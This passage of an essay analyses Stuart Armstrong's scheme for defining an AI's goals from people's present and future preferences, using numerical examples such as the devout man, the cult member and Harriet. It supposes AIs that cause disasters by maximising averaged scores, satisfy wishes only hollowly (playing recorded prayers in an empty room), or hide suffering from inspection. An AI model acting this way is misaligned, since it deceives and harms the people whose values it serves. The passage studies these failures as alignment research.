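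The argument works best for fears that all of a person's selves share. Hardly any future version of the dieter would want an AI to torture her or end human life. If all her selves rank an ordinary safe life above those outcomes, that rules the outcomes out however the selves are weighted.

A safe procedure can become unsafe if the person later loses the fear that prevented a disaster. Suppose that someone's other preferences favour a disaster by 30 points and a fear counts 50 points against it. The present total is −20, so the AI avoids the disaster. The person's future self has the same preferences without the fear. If present and future preferences are weighted equally, the fear counts only 25 points against the disaster, the total is +5, and the AI causes it. The present fear prevents the disaster only if λ, the weight on future preferences, is below 0.4.

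People are most likely to lose the fears that concern a change in their own values. The devout man dreads losing his faith, but stops dreading this once he has lost it. The first Armstrong would be horrified by a lifeless world, but the seventh wants to create one. Fears that a person's present and future selves share therefore give much less protection against coming to like what the person now hates than against things the person will always hate.

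Agreement today also doesn't show that people will agree later. People with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought is not convinced that this is a good reason to be optimistic about moral convergence. The same caution applies to one person over time. The dieter and her later selves may all value health, but they could still disagree about how much enjoyment or independence to give up for it once a powerful AI can offer them far more extreme trades.

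### Whether more resources make compromise easy

Armstrong also expected conflicts between preferences to become easier to settle as AI makes more resources available. Most preferences have diminishing returns, meaning that the more someone has of a thing, the less they gain from an extra unit. So an AI with vast resources will eventually do better by giving a little to a neglected preference than by adding more to a satisfied one.

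Suppose the present and future selves want different things, and each self's utility is the square root of the budget that the AI spends on it, up to a maximum of 1. With a total budget of 1 and equal weights, the AI spends half on each. Each self's utility is then about 0.71, which puts the present self just above the floor. If λ rises to 0.6, the present self receives only 31% of the budget, and its utility falls to 0.55. But if the budget doubles, the AI can fully satisfy both selves, and λ makes no difference.

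*The low cost of human preference incoherence* makes a related argument about the quirks and biases that Armstrong's procedure would preserve. It compares them to a single government price control on bread. Bakers respond with smaller loaves and more cake, and the economy loses little. Similarly, an AI could satisfy an excessive fear of terrorism with impressive but cheap security measures, while spending most of its effort on more common causes of death. As AI becomes more powerful, it will find more ways to satisfy a quirk while sacrificing little else.

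A reader of the post found the bread example worrying because an AI might get around real preferences as easily as biases. The reply was that the AI would also be satisfying the preferences it got around. That is reassuring only if the utility function describes those preferences well. For example, an AI could technically satisfy the devout man's wish to keep his observances by playing recorded prayers in an empty room. If his utility function gives that a high score, a floor on the score will not prevent it.

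More resources do not resolve conflicts between preferences that exclude each other. With enough resources, the devout man could have both a chapel and a boat, but he still could not raise his daughter both inside and outside his faith. Some values are also all-or-nothing. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* mentions people who strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture that is 99.99% total utilitarianism. For them, more resources only enlarge the remaining 0.01%. The seventh Armstrong, who wants no life anywhere, could not share a universe with the first, however many resources there were.

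Greater wealth can therefore increase or reduce safety. In the earlier example, keeping his observances scores 1 now and 0 later, while leaving the community scores 0.6 and 1. If greater wealth adds a compromise that scores 0.9 and 0.8, equal weights will choose it, and leaving will win only if λ is above 0.6. But wealth could equally have added the coastal university, which made a safe set of options dangerous. Armstrong's argument gives good reason to expect more compromises, but it does not show that they will become available before the new disasters do, or that they will score higher.

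### Whether a disaster could be impossible to describe

A world might be terrible in ways too complicated for anyone to explain, so that people who examine it see nothing wrong. Armstrong accepted that a powerful AI trying to build such a "hellworld" could probably make the world's bad features too complex to describe. But he argued that a trustworthy AI could at least summarise what was wrong. A hellworld violates people's values, and those values are derived from people by some procedure, so the AI could name the value violated and the part of the procedure that produced that value. If it could not, it is hard to see in what sense the world would violate their values.

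This argument depends on an AI that is honest and always improves people's understanding. Armstrong was very sceptical that anyone could build one, and thought that whoever did would probably have solved the whole problem of making AI safe. When Sotala suggested that it would be easier to check a world for large amounts of suffering, Armstrong replied that this could be impossible if a superintelligence had hidden the suffering. He also worried that some worlds might be bad without anyone being able to prove it, just as some mathematical truths have no proof within a given system.

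Even if he is right, the argument does not make averaging safe. The disasters in the examples are easy to describe. An AI could tell the devout man in one sentence that it plans to take him out of his community, and that he would rate his new life 0.6. It would still go ahead, because it chooses the plan with the highest average score. A description helps only if someone can act on it, for example by vetoing any plan that the AI predicts will fall below the present floor.

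It also matters whether the present or the future person hears the description. If the AI explains its plan after the man has lost his faith, he will probably approve. Long explanations can also change the listener's values. When a reader asked why so few things could be described without altering people's values, Armstrong asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture and keep theirs. The AI should therefore give the present person short summaries before it acts. Armstrong suggested that it could also list the plausible ways of defining the person's values and say which of them count the plan as a disaster. For the devout man's move, it would report that the plan is a disaster by his present preferences but not by his future ones.

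### Wei Dai's objection about bad meta-preferences

Wei Dai's complaint that many people have terrible meta-preferences also bears on safety. People whose meta-preferences differ will probably end up with different values, and if there are moral truths, they cannot all be right. Wei Dai thought that avoiding a terrible outcome might then require overruling people's views on how to reason about values, which Armstrong's scheme does not do.

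This objection judges disaster by a standard outside the person's own preferences, so none of the protections for the present self answers it. Imagine a cult member whose love for his sister has weight 60 and whose wish to obey the leader, who wants him to cut her off, has weight 30. He also has a meta-preference of weight 50 that family ties should not count. Under Armstrong's 2019 rule, the weight of his love falls to 10, below that of obedience, and the AI helps him cut off his sister. This happens even with λ = 0, when future preferences have no weight. If the resulting function defines the present floor, the floor will protect his obedience. Adding future preferences may make no difference, because his meta-preferences also influence which futures count as reasonable.

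Armstrong proposed giving ordinary preferences more weight in such cases. This works for the cult member. If the AI halves the weight of his meta-preference, his love for his sister keeps a weight of 35, which is more than the weight of his wish to obey.

But the same rule also weakens good meta-preferences. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not. Suppose her malice has weight 40 and her wish to be rid of it has weight 45. Under the original rule, the malice disappears. If the AI halves the weight of her wish to 22.5, the malice keeps a weight of 17.5, and the AI has some reason to hurt her colleague. To help both people, the AI would have to halve the cult member's meta-preference and leave Harriet's alone. But the two meta-preferences have the same structure, since each rejects a strong desire. The AI can tell them apart only by judging that love for a sister is worth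 keeping and malice is not, which again requires an outside standard.

Armstrong did not object to adding some outside assumptions. He saw them as a small shift from one adequate outcome to another, and said he would defer to anyone who had compelling reasons for a particular view of ethics, though he thought it unlikely that anyone did. Wei Dai worried that the shift might need to be large. He thought the result would be terrible if, for example, total hedonic utilitarianism were the true moral theory and Armstrong's procedure devoted only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it.

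Changing the weight given to future preferences would not settle this disagreement, because the future selves may be as mistaken as the present one. Designers can add a narrow outside rule, such as refusing to help anyone harm other people, without deciding which moral theory is true. That rule would protect Harriet's colleague, but it would not determine whether the AI should help the cult member leave his sister, which he now wants to do and may never regret.
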